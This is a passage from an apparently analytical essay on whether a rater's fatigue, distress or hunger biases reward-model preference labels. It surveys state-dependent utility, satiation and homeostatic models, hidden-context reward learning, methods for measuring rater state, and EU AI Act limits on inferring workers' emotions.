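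Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs of replies in which the reply with the unwanted trait was always labeled as worse. Average disagreement with human judges across the five traits they studied fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long replies during training, the replies got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. Tests on a fixed set of existing replies can't reveal it, so they recommend measuring several traits in the replies a model produces after optimisation. A developer who penalised consolation would need to check that the chatbot's replies had not become flattering or falsely cheerful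 instead.

### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

Another option is to send each item to whoever is in the best condition to judge it. Diana Mortágua simulated this in a master's thesis, *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*. A recommender assigned each item to one of 30 simulated annotators based on past accuracy, current mood and fatigue. An annotator's accuracy rose or fell by 6% for each point their mood was above or below their own average on a ten-point scale. It also fell by 2% after 50 annotations and by another 2% after every further 20. In a second version, each of these drops was 4%.

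The recommender obtained 36.78% more correct labels than choosing annotators by past accuracy alone in the first version, and 42.34% more in the second. The models trained on the labels improved much less, by 2.49% and 3.65%. Mortágua describes the advantage as expected, because the recommender considers the same factors that determine the simulated annotators' errors.

Some of the advantage probably comes from a weak comparison. A system that looks only at past accuracy tends to send work to the same few people and wear them out. Each run involved at most 1,224 annotations over two simulated days. A simple rota would have prevented fatigue without anyone having to report their mood, because each of the thirty people would have done about 41 annotations, fewer than the 50 at which fatigue begins.

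The figure of 6% per point of mood comes from research on happiness and productivity, not on labelling. In the literature review, Mortágua starts from studies that found a 12% increase in productivity with greater happiness, and halves that figure because part of the gain may be speed. In the methods chapter, Mortágua instead starts from about 8%, a similar finding converted to a ten-point scale, and reduces it to 6% because the simulation accounts for speed under fatigue.

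In *Happiness and Productivity*, one of the studies behind these figures, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2010) paid people to add sets of five two-digit numbers against the clock. Those who had first watched ten minutes of comedy were 12% more productive, but only in quantity. The researchers report that "Precision remains unaltered." If labelling is like this task, mood should have no effect on its accuracy.

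The other main source is a study of British Telecom call centres by Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* Every week for six months, they asked about 1,800 sales workers to pick one of five faces to show how happy they had felt. To isolate the effect of happiness on sales, they used changes in mood that followed bad local weather. Happier workers sold more because they made more calls per hour and turned more of those calls into sales. The second effect concerns the quality of the work, but persuading a customer to buy broadband is very different from comparing two replies. Bellet and colleagues also cite a study of American call centres in which better mood went with slower work.

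Mortágua found no figures for the effect of fatigue and assumed the 2% and 4%.

Even with better figures, this method would be hard to apply to preference labels. The simulated annotators labelled things like handwritten digits and tumours, which have right answers, so it makes sense to ask whether a cheerful annotator is more accurate. The grief pair has no right answer, and sending it to the happiest rater available would replace the preferences of strained people with those of cheerful people, who may be too quick to tell a bereaved user to call a friend.

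## The view that state changes what people want: state-dependent utility and satiation

Many ordinary wants change with a person's bodily state. Offered a loaf of bread or a novel, someone who has just eaten will probably take the novel, and after a day without food the same person will take the bread. The hungry choice needs no correcting, because the person understands both items correctly, would choose the same way on any other hungry day, and could have predicted the choice while full. This makes it hard to accept, for such wants, the bias view that the rested rater's judgment is correct and the strained rater's is a departure from it.

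This is awkward for the noise view too, which counts a change of verdict as noise if the person has learned nothing in between. Someone who switches from the novel to the bread has learned nothing about either, but their need for food has changed. The noise test suits fingerprint matching because whether two prints match does not depend on when the analyst last ate, whereas the analyst's desire for food does.

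### Utility that depends on the state

Economists describe such cases with state-dependent utility, written u(c, s), the utility of getting c when in state s. Some invented numbers for the bread and the novel:

| | Hungry | Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 0 |
| Novel | 1 | 1 |

The person takes the item with the higher number in whichever column applies, so both choices maximise the same function. The choices look inconsistent only to someone who doesn't know which column applies.

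Suppose the person is hungry half the time. A shop that had to send the same item every day should send bread, which is worth 1.5 on average, while the novel is worth 1. A shop that knew whether the person was hungry could choose the better item each day and deliver an average of 2. A reward model that isn't given the person's state is like the first shop. If the numbers are Bradley-Terry scores, it will rate bread slightly above the novel every time, even when the person has just had lunch.

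Economists developed state-dependent utility to deal with uncertainty. By "state" they mean a state of nature, such as rain or illness, that the person may not know in advance. Expected utility theory had usually given each outcome a single utility, whatever the state. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, instead give a utility to each pair of a prize and a state, so the same prize can be worth more in one state than in another. Their examples include insurance on things that money can't replace, such as life, health and heirlooms, and a football fan who goes to the stadium only if the chance of rain is below 10% and otherwise watches the game on television. Utilities of 10 for the stadium in dry weather, 0 for the stadium in rain and 9 for television would produce this rule. If the chance of rain is p, the stadium's expected utility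 is 10 × (1 − p), which is above 9 only when p is below 10%.

A hungry rater already knows the state, so no probability comes into it. (When the state is uncertain, Dreze and Rustichini note in a survey of the field, observed choices may not reveal the person's probabilities, and separating utility from other causes of choice is a problem for preference labels as well.)

### How chronic illness changes the value of money

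Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, estimated how the value of extra consumption changes as people become ill. Illness could lower or raise that value, since someone with bad knees may get less from a holiday but a great deal from a stairlift. They used the Health and Retirement Study, which follows elderly and near-elderly people over time, and combined data on health and permanent income with measures of subjective well-being as a proxy for utility.

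The estimate depends on how the link between income and well-being changes with health. Suppose richer people score 10 points higher on well-being than poorer people when both are healthy. If illness lowers everyone's well-being by the same amount, the difference stays at 10 points, and the extra income adds as much well-being as before. If the difference shrinks to 8 points, the extra income adds a fifth less.

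Finkelstein and colleagues found that the marginal utility of consumption, meaning the utility of a little extra spending, declines as health worsens. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a 10–25% decline in marginal utility relative to its level with no chronic disease. The decline appeared across a wide range of specifications and assumptions, and they could clearly reject the hypothesis that marginal utility does not depend on health. Their calibrations suggest that an effect of this size can substantially change the optimal levels of health insurance benefits and lifetime saving.

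This is good evidence that utility depends on state, though it relies on well-being answers, and illness could change how people use the answer scale as well as how they feel. We can infer little from it about the size of the effect in raters, because a chronic disease lasts for years and so is more like a trait than a passing condition. A missed lunch could have a larger or smaller effect. The estimate also covers consumption as a whole. If illness reduced the value of everything by 20%, a sick person would still rank any two purchases in the same order. For someone to switch from the novel to the bread, their state has to change the value of one relative to the other.

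### Satiation

Eating is the most familiar cause of such a switch. In the standard economic model, the utility of consuming an amount x is v(x), computed afresh in every period, so dinner is worth as much after a heavy lunch as after none. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, give the person a satiation level y, a stock left over from earlier consumption. The utility of consuming x is then the amount it adds to that stock's value:

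utility = v(y + x) − v(y)

The curve v flattens as the total grows, so the same x adds less when y is high. Before the next period the stock decays by a factor γ, between 0 and 1:

next y = γ × (y + x)

If γ is 0, nothing carries over and the model reduces to the standard one. If γ is close to 1, two slices of cake eaten a few seconds apart are worth v(1) − v(0) plus v(2) − v(1), which adds up to the value of two slices eaten together. Under the standard model, they would be worth twice v(1), which is more only because of the few seconds between them.

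In this example, v is the square root function, γ is 0.5, and the person starts with no stock and consumes one unit per period. The second utility column applies if they consume nothing in the second period.

| Period | Stock, no rest | Utility, no rest | Stock, with rest | Utility, with rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 (consumes nothing) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

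A model with one fixed value per item would probably value the first item at 0.66, the average of its three utilities without a rest. If a second item is worth 0.60 every time, the model will recommend the first item in all three periods, for a total of 1.97. The person would do better to choose the first item, then the second, then the first again, for a total of 2.22. Those choices would seem to show wavering, and the fixed-value model would have to treat at least one of them as an error.

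The 0.66 isn't a stable property of the item either. Its utility falls to 0.41 if the person consumes it in every period for a long time, and settles at 0.58 if they consume it every second period. Of two people with identical tastes, the one who gets the item half as often would therefore appear to value it about 40% more.

*Satiation in Discounted Utility*, Baucells and Sarin's companion paper, notes that the model matches the standard one when occasions are far enough apart that no satiation carries over from one to the next. A fixed value may therefore be adequate for a restaurant that someone visits once a year.

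Past consumption can also make people want more. Baucells and Sarin combine satiation with habituation, in which people get used to a level of consumption and feel only what exceeds it. If this reference level moves halfway to the latest amount, one unit in the second period of the example is worth 0.29 instead of 0.52, but raising the amount from one unit to two adds 0.41 instead of 0.36. The person enjoys the usual amount less and gains more from an increase. Habituation also slows satiation, which Baucells and Sarin use to explain why someone used to classical music can listen to it all day.

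Recommender systems are often built on a simpler assumption, that people come to like what they know. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) study users whose probability of choosing each item on a menu depends on their past choices, with recent choices counting more. Some of their results assume that preference for an item generally rises with familiarity, which they describe as a widely used assumption. So a developer who knows that someone has just heard a song three times still needs to find out whether that person would like a fourth hearing more or less.

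### Rebounding bandits

A system that recommends songs has to learn how quickly people tire of each one while it is also trying to please them. Machine-learning researchers study such problems as multi-armed bandits. A program repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward only for the one it chose. In the usual version, each arm's average reward is constant. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let it fall with use and recover with rest. Each arm has a base reward b and a satiation level s, and a play pays:

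reward = b − λ × s

The parameter λ sets how much satiation lowers the reward. The satiation level s follows the same rule as Baucells and Sarin's stock. It stays at zero until the first play, then rises by one with each play and shrinks by the factor γ, with random noise added. With b = 3, λ = 3, γ = 0.5 and no noise, three plays in a row give rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0.75. If the program skips the second step, the play at the third step gives 2.25.

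A greedy program always plays whatever pays most now. Suppose song A has a base reward of 1 and song B a base reward of 1.75, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 for both, and the listener has time for three plays. This is a small case of Liu and colleagues' own counterexample:

| Step | Greedy choice | Reward | Better plan | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1.75 | B | 1.75 |
| 2 | B | 1.25 | A | 1.00 |
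| 3 | A or B | 1.00 | B | 1.50 |
| Total | | 4.00 | | 4.25 |

At the second step B still yields more than A, so the greedy program plays it again. The better plan skips B at that step, which loses 0.25 but lets B recover, and gains 0.50 at the next step.

Two plays of the same song d steps apart cost λγ^d in lost reward, so a good plan keeps repeats far apart. If all the songs have the same b, λ and γ, and there is no noise, the greedy program does this automatically. It plays each song in turn, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other order does better. The program doesn't even need to know the three numbers. Once songs differ, the greedy program can lose out by returning to a favorite too soon. (People may do this too. Baucells and Sarin show that deciding each period separately gives substantially worse results than planning ahead.)

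Finding the best sequence takes a lot of computation because the number of possible satiation levels grows exponentially with the number of steps. Liu and colleagues therefore plan a few steps at a time. In a simulation with five arms and 30 steps, planning all 30 steps at once took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to 15 steps ahead took no more than two seconds and earned a similar total reward.

When the program doesn't know how satiating each arm is, it uses a method that Liu and colleagues call Explore-Estimate-Plan. It begins by playing each arm many times in a row. The first play reveals the base reward, since satiation is still zero, and later plays show how far the reward has dropped below it. In the example that paid 3, 1.5 and 0.75, a fourth play would pay 0.375, so the drops are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each drop is half the previous one plus 1.5. The general rule is:

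next drop = γ × (this drop) + λγ

A straight-line fit therefore has a slope of 0.5, which is γ, and an intercept of 1.5, which is λγ, so λ is 3. With noise, the fit is approximate, and its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of plays. The program then plans a few steps at a time, as if the estimates were correct.

Over T steps, the method's total shortfall against the best plans of the same length grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per step tends to zero. In simulations of 60 to 400 steps, the total shortfall grew at about that rate.

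The exploration would be hard on a real listener. It takes about T^(2/3) of the T steps, so with 1,000 steps and five songs, the listener would hear each song about 20 times in a row. Liu and colleagues play the arms this way because their estimates need evenly spaced observations. They also treat each arm's satiation as separate, though they point out that a diner who is sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid the next one too. Their algorithm receives a numerical reward after every play, which a preference label does not supply.

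*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) describes a learner that keeps a range of plausible rewards for each option, where the reward depends on a state that evolves from an unknown starting point.

A reward model that scores one reply at a time has the same limitation as the greedy program. Even if it predicted exactly what a user wants today, it would not account for how today's reply changes what the user will want tomorrow.

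### Reward as the reduction of a bodily need

Satiation models describe how a want fades and returns, but they take its starting strength as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the strength from the needs of the body. They represent an animal's condition as a list of quantities, H, such as its temperature, glucose and water, each with an ideal value called a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the animal is from its set points:

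D(H) = (sum over all quantities of |set point − current value|^n)^(1/m)

If an outcome K changes the body from H to H + K, its reward is the fall in drive:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

The constants m and n determine how strongly large deficits count. Taking m = 2 and n = 4, here is what the same meal, which supplies two units of food, is worth to an animal in four conditions:

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward of the meal |
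|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

The meal is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to one that is also thirsty. An animal that has had enough is worse off for eating it. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit the first two effects. Hungrier rats work harder for food, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. They also remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. So for the person choosing between bread and a novel, hunger may make bread more attractive and the novel less so.

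The value in the last row depends on whether excess is harmful. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes an alternative that counts only deficits, on the grounds that a sated agent would not try to return to the point where hunger begins. Under that alternative, the meal would be worth 0 to the animal with no deficit.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises the total of these rewards, giving less weight to later ones, minimises its total deviation from the set points, weighted in the same way. The discounting is necessary because without it, an animal that strayed far from its set points and later recovered would earn the same total reward as one that stayed close throughout, since its losses and gains would cancel.

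This result supports the claim that the hungry person is not mistaken, because taking bread when hungry serves the constant goal of regulating the body, even though the reward of bread changes from hour to hour. It also makes "the preference changed" ambiguous, since the person's ranking of bread and the novel has changed while the function that produces the ranking is the same.

A want that depends on the body's state can still fail to meet the body's need. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste, smell and feel in the mouth, so on their account a choice serves the body only if that estimate is right on average. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when they received it by mouth, but not when the same amount went directly into the stomach, although it relieved their thirst just as well. The same idea would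 explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories.

Recent work has mostly applied the theory to robots and software. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews versions that use deep neural networks, including some in which simulated bodies learned to move because they had to fetch food. It also reports a proposal to extend the theory to money, with financial goals as the set points. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the theory to eating over long periods. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives navigating agents a signal that rises as energy falls and time pressure grows, and that makes them avoid actions with high penalties.

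It isn't clear that needs which refill over time help a machine learn. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents had to solve simulated puzzles, and the researchers predicted that such needs would speed up learning. All four of their preregistered predictions failed. Agents with refilling needs first solved the task after a median of 311,832 steps, against 283,424 for agents whose needs did not refill, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier advantage had come mainly from subgoals the researchers built in by hand. This engineering result leaves open how well the theory describes animals and people.

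### Text meant for someone else

In all these models, the person whose state determines an item's value also receives the item. The hungry person eats the bread, and the bored listener hears the song. But a rater usually judges text that someone else will read.

Suppose the hungry person is a volunteer packing parcels for people who have eaten, and each parcel has room for either bread or a novel. By the earlier numbers, the novel is worth 1 to the recipient and the bread is worth 0. A volunteer who packs bread because it looks delicious makes a mistake, since they have evaluated u(c, s) using their own state instead of the recipient's. It would not be a mistake for the same volunteer to choose the bread to take home.

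A prompt often reveals the user's state. In the grief case, the bereaved user mentions the death and the sleepless nights. An ordinary reward model, which gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y), can therefore score consolation higher for this user than for someone asking about train times. State-dependent utility justifies that difference. It does not justify letting the score depend on the rater's bad shift, because the shift did not change the user's state.

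The rater's condition may still affect the label. Yoshida and colleagues cite recent evidence that hunger alters social behaviour and even parenting, so its influence extends beyond food choices. But the theory does not imply that hunger brings a rater's judgments closer to what the user needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies pairs of artificial agents, and in one condition each agent receives its partner's internal state as an input, separate from its own. A rater does not receive the user's internal state and must infer it from the prompt.

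The bread analogy works much better when the rater wrote the prompt. It may also work for a contractor who imagines being the user, but only if they imagine the user's state as well as the question.

Satiation can make a rater's preferences differ from a user's even when both are calm and well fed. A rater who spends an hour on grief prompts may read much the same consoling opening many times, while each user reads it once. If its appeal faded as in the square-root example, the opening would be worth 0.46 to the rater on the third reading and 1.00 to the user. The rater's label could then accurately reflect the rater's own preference but understate the opening's value to the user.

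## How a reward model can take the rater's state as an input

Suppose a rater scores a reply by a weighted sum of its accuracy and warmth, and the weights depend on the rater's state. When calm, the rater gives accuracy a weight of 1.0 and warmth 0.2, but when distressed, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. One reply has one unit of accuracy and no warmth, and the other has one unit of warmth and no accuracy.

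| Rater's state | Score of accurate reply | Score of warm reply | Score gap | Chance of choosing accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Distressed | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 40% |

With equal numbers of labels from the two states, raters prefer the accurate reply 55% of the time, so an ordinary reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.18. That is much too small for the calm rater and has the wrong sign for the distressed one. The same averaging happens across people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones. A shared reward model scores the two styles about equally, which suits neither user.

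### Recording the state with each label

If every label comes with a note of the rater's state, the developer can simply give the model the note. Let s be 0 for calm and 1 for distressed. The weight on accuracy is then 1.0 − 0.5s, the weight on warmth is 0.2 + 0.7s, and the gap between the two replies is:

score gap = 0.8 − 1.2s

Training works as before, except that the model now has four numbers to learn instead of two.

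In this toy case, 100 labels from each state would be enough to estimate the 1.2 with a standard error of about 0.3, so a developer could detect the effect with little data. A real reward model has vastly more than four adjustable numbers, and distress may matter for grief prompts but not at all for coding, so the developer would need far more data.

A reward model can need less data from each rater if it assumes that context changes how much each quality matters while the underlying preference stays fixed. *Context Matters* (2025) does this for robots. If a stove becomes too hot to be near, the robot should change its route, even though its owner's preference for safety over efficiency hasn't changed. The method learns the preference and the importance of each feature separately, using comparisons designed to isolate that importance, and 12 people used it to teach a robot their own contextual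 preferences. In the example above, distress multiplies the weight on accuracy by 0.5 and the weight on warmth by 4.5. Nobody knows whether such multipliers are the same for everyone, but if they were, a developer could estimate them from all the raters together and apply them to someone who had only ever worked calm.

When the reward model is itself a language model, the developer could write the state into the prompt as a sentence, such as "the rater has been working for six hours". This is easy, but the model may not make good use of it. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reward models given a user's past comparisons in the prompt largely fail to learn the preferences those comparisons express. It proposes test-time training, which adjusts the model itself on the user's comparisons before it scores anything new. This method outperformed existing ones.

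Other recent work is more encouraging about conditioning in general. *PersRM-R1* (2025) presents a reward model that judges replies using a few examples from the user. It reached 93.8% and 94.6% accuracy on two personalisation benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for an ordinary reward model of similar size. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several reward models with a router, a component that uses the context to weight each model. With only 50 context-labelled examples per attribute, the router generalised to users it had not seen, and more examples improved it further. If rater state behaved like those attributes, a developer could measure it for only a small share of labels.

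That is very uncertain. These models condition on stated criteria or on what a user has liked before, which are mostly stable and plainly visible in the text, whereas a bad shift is temporary and not plainly visible there.

### Giving each reply a range of scores

Even if the developer has no record of the rater's state, the model can still learn that information is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who introduced the term "hidden context" for such information, first work out how it affects an ordinary reward model.

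They prove that the model ranks replies by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other replies. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare all pairs equally often. For example, the bereaved user might get one of three replies: a practical one, a consoling one, or one that only refers the user to a counselling service. Calm raters, who supply 60% of the labels, rank them from best to worst as practical, consoling, referral. Distressed raters rank them consoling, referral, practical.

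| Reply | Against practical | Against consoling | Against referral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Consoling | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Referral | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted model ranks the consoling reply highest, although 60% of raters who compare it with the practical reply choose the practical one. If the developer removes the referral from the dataset, the model ranks the practical reply above the consoling one. So when the model isn't given the rater's state, its ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies the developer included.

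Borda count also underweights strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The poorer students badly need the information, but they are outnumbered, so the model learns to leave it out. A model could likewise give too little weight to what raters strongly want in a rare state. Real raters waver, so a stronger want does produce a more lopsided choice rate, but that rate can't exceed 100%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking is correct when hidden context varies each reply's value independently and with the same distribution, much as the noise view requires. They also prove that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone.

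Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a spread of possible scores. In one version the spread is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model is fitted with:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. The spread of the scores is meant to capture hidden context, so it stays wide no matter how many labels are collected.

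Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The model's training data didn't include which criterion each rater had used. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. For the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the two together. The lower value showed that a variable was missing, but not which one. Similarly, a low r² on grief prompts would show that something other than the text was affecting the labels, which might be distress, the raters' backgrounds, or a vague instruction.

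The spread can also guide training. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its range, in the ladder version, cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring by the average of the range gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low end. In the two-weight example, this kind of scoring favours the accurate reply (worst score 0.5) over the warm one (worst score 0.2), even for a distraught user.

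A model that gives each reply its own range of scores also cannot represent that the warm reply's score rises when the accurate reply's score falls. The accurate reply scores 1.0 or 0.5, and the warm one 0.2 or 0.9. The model draws the two scores independently, so it predicts that raters will choose the accurate reply 75% of the time, because that reply scores higher in three of the four combinations. But 1.0 occurs only with 0.2, and 0.5 only with 0.9, so raters who always chose the reply they scored higher would choose the accurate one half the time.

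### Keeping whole reward functions

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection for hidden context that persists from one label to the next, such as who the rater is. Its method, POPL, learns a set of reward functions, each of which scores every reply from a single point of view.

The program starts with a random pool of candidate functions and chooses among them by lexicase selection. It shuffles the labels and, for each one in turn, discards the candidates that rank the pair incorrectly, unless that would discard all of them. The candidates left at the end go into the next pool. After many shuffles, the program makes small random changes to the survivors and begins again.

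Take three candidates with the weights of the calm rater, the distressed rater and their average (0.75 for accuracy, 0.55 for warmth). There are three labels:

- A calm rater chose the accurate reply over the warm one.
- A calm rater chose the accurate reply over a reply three times as warm.
- A distressed rater chose the warm reply over the accurate one.

If the shuffle puts the distressed rater's label first, only the distressed candidate survives. If it puts the very warm reply first, only the calm candidate survives, since 1.0 is higher than 0.6, while the average candidate scores that reply 1.65 against 0.75. The remaining orders also leave only the calm candidate. The average candidate never survives, although it is roughly what ordinary training would produce.

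To serve a particular person, the developer then picks the function that best fits a few of that person's labels. In a simulation with two hidden groups, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a sample 2% the size of the training set and recovered suitable functions for both groups, whereas an older Bayesian method did so for only one. On the jailbreak test, POPL scored the harmful reply higher 17.6% of the time when they averaged over the set of functions, and 15.0% with cautious scoring. That beats ordinary training but not the best figure from distributional preference learning. POPL reuses a trained reward model and retunes only the last layer, which takes under an hour on one processor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

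The theory behind POPL assumes that labels contain no noise. A calm rater in the two-weight example picks the warm reply 31% of the time by chance, and lexicase selection treats each of those labels as a real preference to satisfy. It selects functions that satisfy many labels more often, which should help, but some functions in the set may still fit noise.

### A state lasts for a session

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider groups of people, and a person's identity carries over from one day to the next. A rater's state usually persists within a session but not across sessions, so the labels a rater gives on Monday morning may need a different reward function from the ones the same rater gives on Thursday night. To adapt POPL to rater state, a developer would pick a function for each session.

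Grouping labels by session helps because one label is only weak evidence of the rater's state. If a rater is equally likely to be calm or distressed and chooses the accurate reply over the warm one, the probability that the rater is calm rises only from 50% to 63%. If the rater judges ten such pairs in one session and chooses the accurate reply seven times, it rises to 86%.

This calculation would mistake someone who values accuracy for someone who is calm. The developer therefore has to compare each session with the same rater's other sessions, treating what stays constant as the trait and what varies as the state. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to an assistant that remembers its users. It keeps a long-term and a short-term vector for each user and updates them at different rates after each exchange. The feedback is crude, since the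 program counts its last reply as a success if the user carries on without complaint and as a failure if the user objects or repeats a request. But the paper proves that the two vectors separate lasting preferences from passing context.

### Inferring a state that switches

States also change during a session, often because of what has already happened in it. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) addresses this for animals and robots. (The model, PRISM, is unrelated to the PRISM dataset.) It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. The model assumes that the agent has a few reward functions, or intentions, and follows one at each step.

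Some earlier models let the intention switch with a fixed probability that depends only on the current intention. Such a model has no memory, so it can't represent a rater who tires after the fortieth distressing prompt. Sheng and colleagues use a small recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the sequence so far, and at each step outputs a probability for each intention. The model combines this with the agent's latest action:

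P(intention k) ∝ (network's probability for k) × (chance of the observed action under k)

Each label would update the network's estimate of the rater's state. Suppose the network's input shows that the rater has spent two hours on prompts about abuse, and the network gives a 30% probability that the rater is calm. The rater then chooses the accurate reply, which a calm rater would choose 69% of the time and a distressed rater 40% of the time. This choice raises the probability that the rater is calm to 42%. At the start of a quiet morning, the same choice might raise it from 80% to 87%.

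Sheng and colleagues first tested the model on simulated agents in a small grid. Each time an agent hit a barrier, a hidden frustration counter went up by one, and the agent's chance of giving up on the goal rose by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. Their model predicted the agents' moves best, and its estimates followed the hidden counter, but a memoryless model did almost as well. When estimating the value of places to an agent that had given up, their model had an average error of 5.6, compared with 6.1 for the memoryless model.

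They also used recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze, where they could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, the model found patterns in the unlabelled data that matched seeking water, heading home and exploring. On new stretches of movement, its fit was equivalent to giving the mouse's actual next move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for the best previous model. This comes closest to showing that a bodily state can be inferred from behaviour alone, but a tired rater's choices between two paragraphs are much less distinctive than a thirsty mouse's run towards water.

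Several limitations make the model hard to use for preference labels. It needs a finite list of situations and actions, it analyses recordings after the fact, and the developer has to choose the number of intentions. When Sheng and colleagues applied it to videos of robot arms, the fit kept improving as they went from two intentions to six, but the extra intentions beyond four corresponded to tiny, meaningless gripper movements. A developer looking for rater states could likewise keep finding more of them, even if the extra ones meant nothing.

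### Measuring the state

A model that takes the rater's state as an input depends on accurate measurement of that state. Suppose the recorded state is wrong for a fifth of the labels in the two-weight example. Raters marked as calm will then choose the accurate reply 63% of the time and raters marked as distressed 46%. The model learns gaps of 0.54 and −0.16, so the effect of distress shrinks from 1.2 to about 0.7, which brings the model partway back to the ordinary reward model, which ignores the state.

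Asking raters about their state is the most direct method, and the only one that detects hunger without a blood test. But contractors who worry about losing work may always tick "fine", and an answer given at the start of a shift is out of date by the end. People may also misjudge their own needs. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes a chatbot trained to be empathetic, reports that how much empathy users say they want can differ from what they need at that moment, and that this causes systematic errors in the reward model. Its developers infer the need from recent conversation instead.

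Time on task is an objective proxy for tiredness and is easy to record, but it doesn't account for raters who arrive tired or nap between batches. It also rises with other things that build up over a shift, such as practice at the task and boredom with similar replies.

Timestamps are weaker still, because the hour of the day is a poor guide to sleep or meals even if the developer knows the rater's time zone. A contractor who labels at 3 a.m. may have just got up.

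Sensors such as webcams, heart-rate bands or software that times keystrokes provide continuous readings without any effort from the rater. But they are intrusive, and their readings are hard to interpret. The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites serious concerns about the science of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and one person may not always express the same emotion the same way.

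None of these methods covers a rater's whole condition, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define as including emotion, attention and self-regulation. A developer might do best to log time on task for every rater and ask a small, paid sample of them how they feel.

### What European law allows

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act restricts some of these methods by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The EU's July 2026 amendments did not change this provision, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

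The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are official but not binding, list happiness, sadness, anger and shame among the emotions, but treat pain and fatigue as physical states outside the ban. They don't mention hunger, which is presumably a physical state too. The ban would therefore prohibit an AI system from detecting when a rater was upset, but not when the same rater was tired.

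According to the guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, a broad category that includes typing rhythm, facial expressions and posture but not the content of written text. The ban applies to virtual workplaces and to contractors, so it covers raters who work from home. The narrow exception for medical and safety uses doesn't extend to general stress monitoring or burnout detection. An employer who qualifies for it may not use the data for anything else, which would rule out training a reward model on it.

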